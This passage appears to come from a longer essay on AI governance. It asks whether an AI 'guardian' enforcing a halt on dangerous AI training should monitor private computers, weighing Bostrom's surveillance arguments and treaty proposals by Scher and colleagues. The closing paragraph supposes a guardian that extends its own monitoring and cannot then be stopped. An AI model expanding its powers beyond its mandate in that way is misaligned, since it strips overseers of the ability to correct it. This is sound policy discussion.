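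The challenge is a good test of what a guardian forbids, but it leaves out the effects of being watched. Bostrom describes people becoming more guarded and conventional when they believe that everything they do is recorded. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. These harms could occur even if the guardian never blocked an action. They would be much harder to undo than a bad law, because anyone who wanted to change the system would have to organise under its surveillance.

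The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues stops well short of covering private computers, since it leaves small training runs and small sets of chips unmonitored. They accept that even this agreement would create some risk of authoritarian control, though less than they expect without one. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of locking in harmful values or a stable global dictatorship as medium under a halt, and the dangers of war, misuse and loss of control as low.

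The argument for monitoring anyway is that it could prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom argues that even people very suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. He imagines a biological weapon that one person could use to kill billions, and compares a state that refuses to monitor its citizens in that situation, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists. Someone who believes that a rival superintelligence would kill everyone can make the same argument with even more lives at stake.

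High stakes could justify monitoring private computers if the monitoring worked and no milder measure could replace it. Neither condition is met today. Nobody has trained a dangerous system on private computers, and a guardian could first try memory limits, restrictions built into new devices and closer control of large clusters. If a gaming card ever became enough to train such a system, the case for monitoring would be much stronger. Whoever gave the guardian its mandate would have to decide beforehand whether it could start monitoring private computers on its own, because afterwards they might have no way to stop it.
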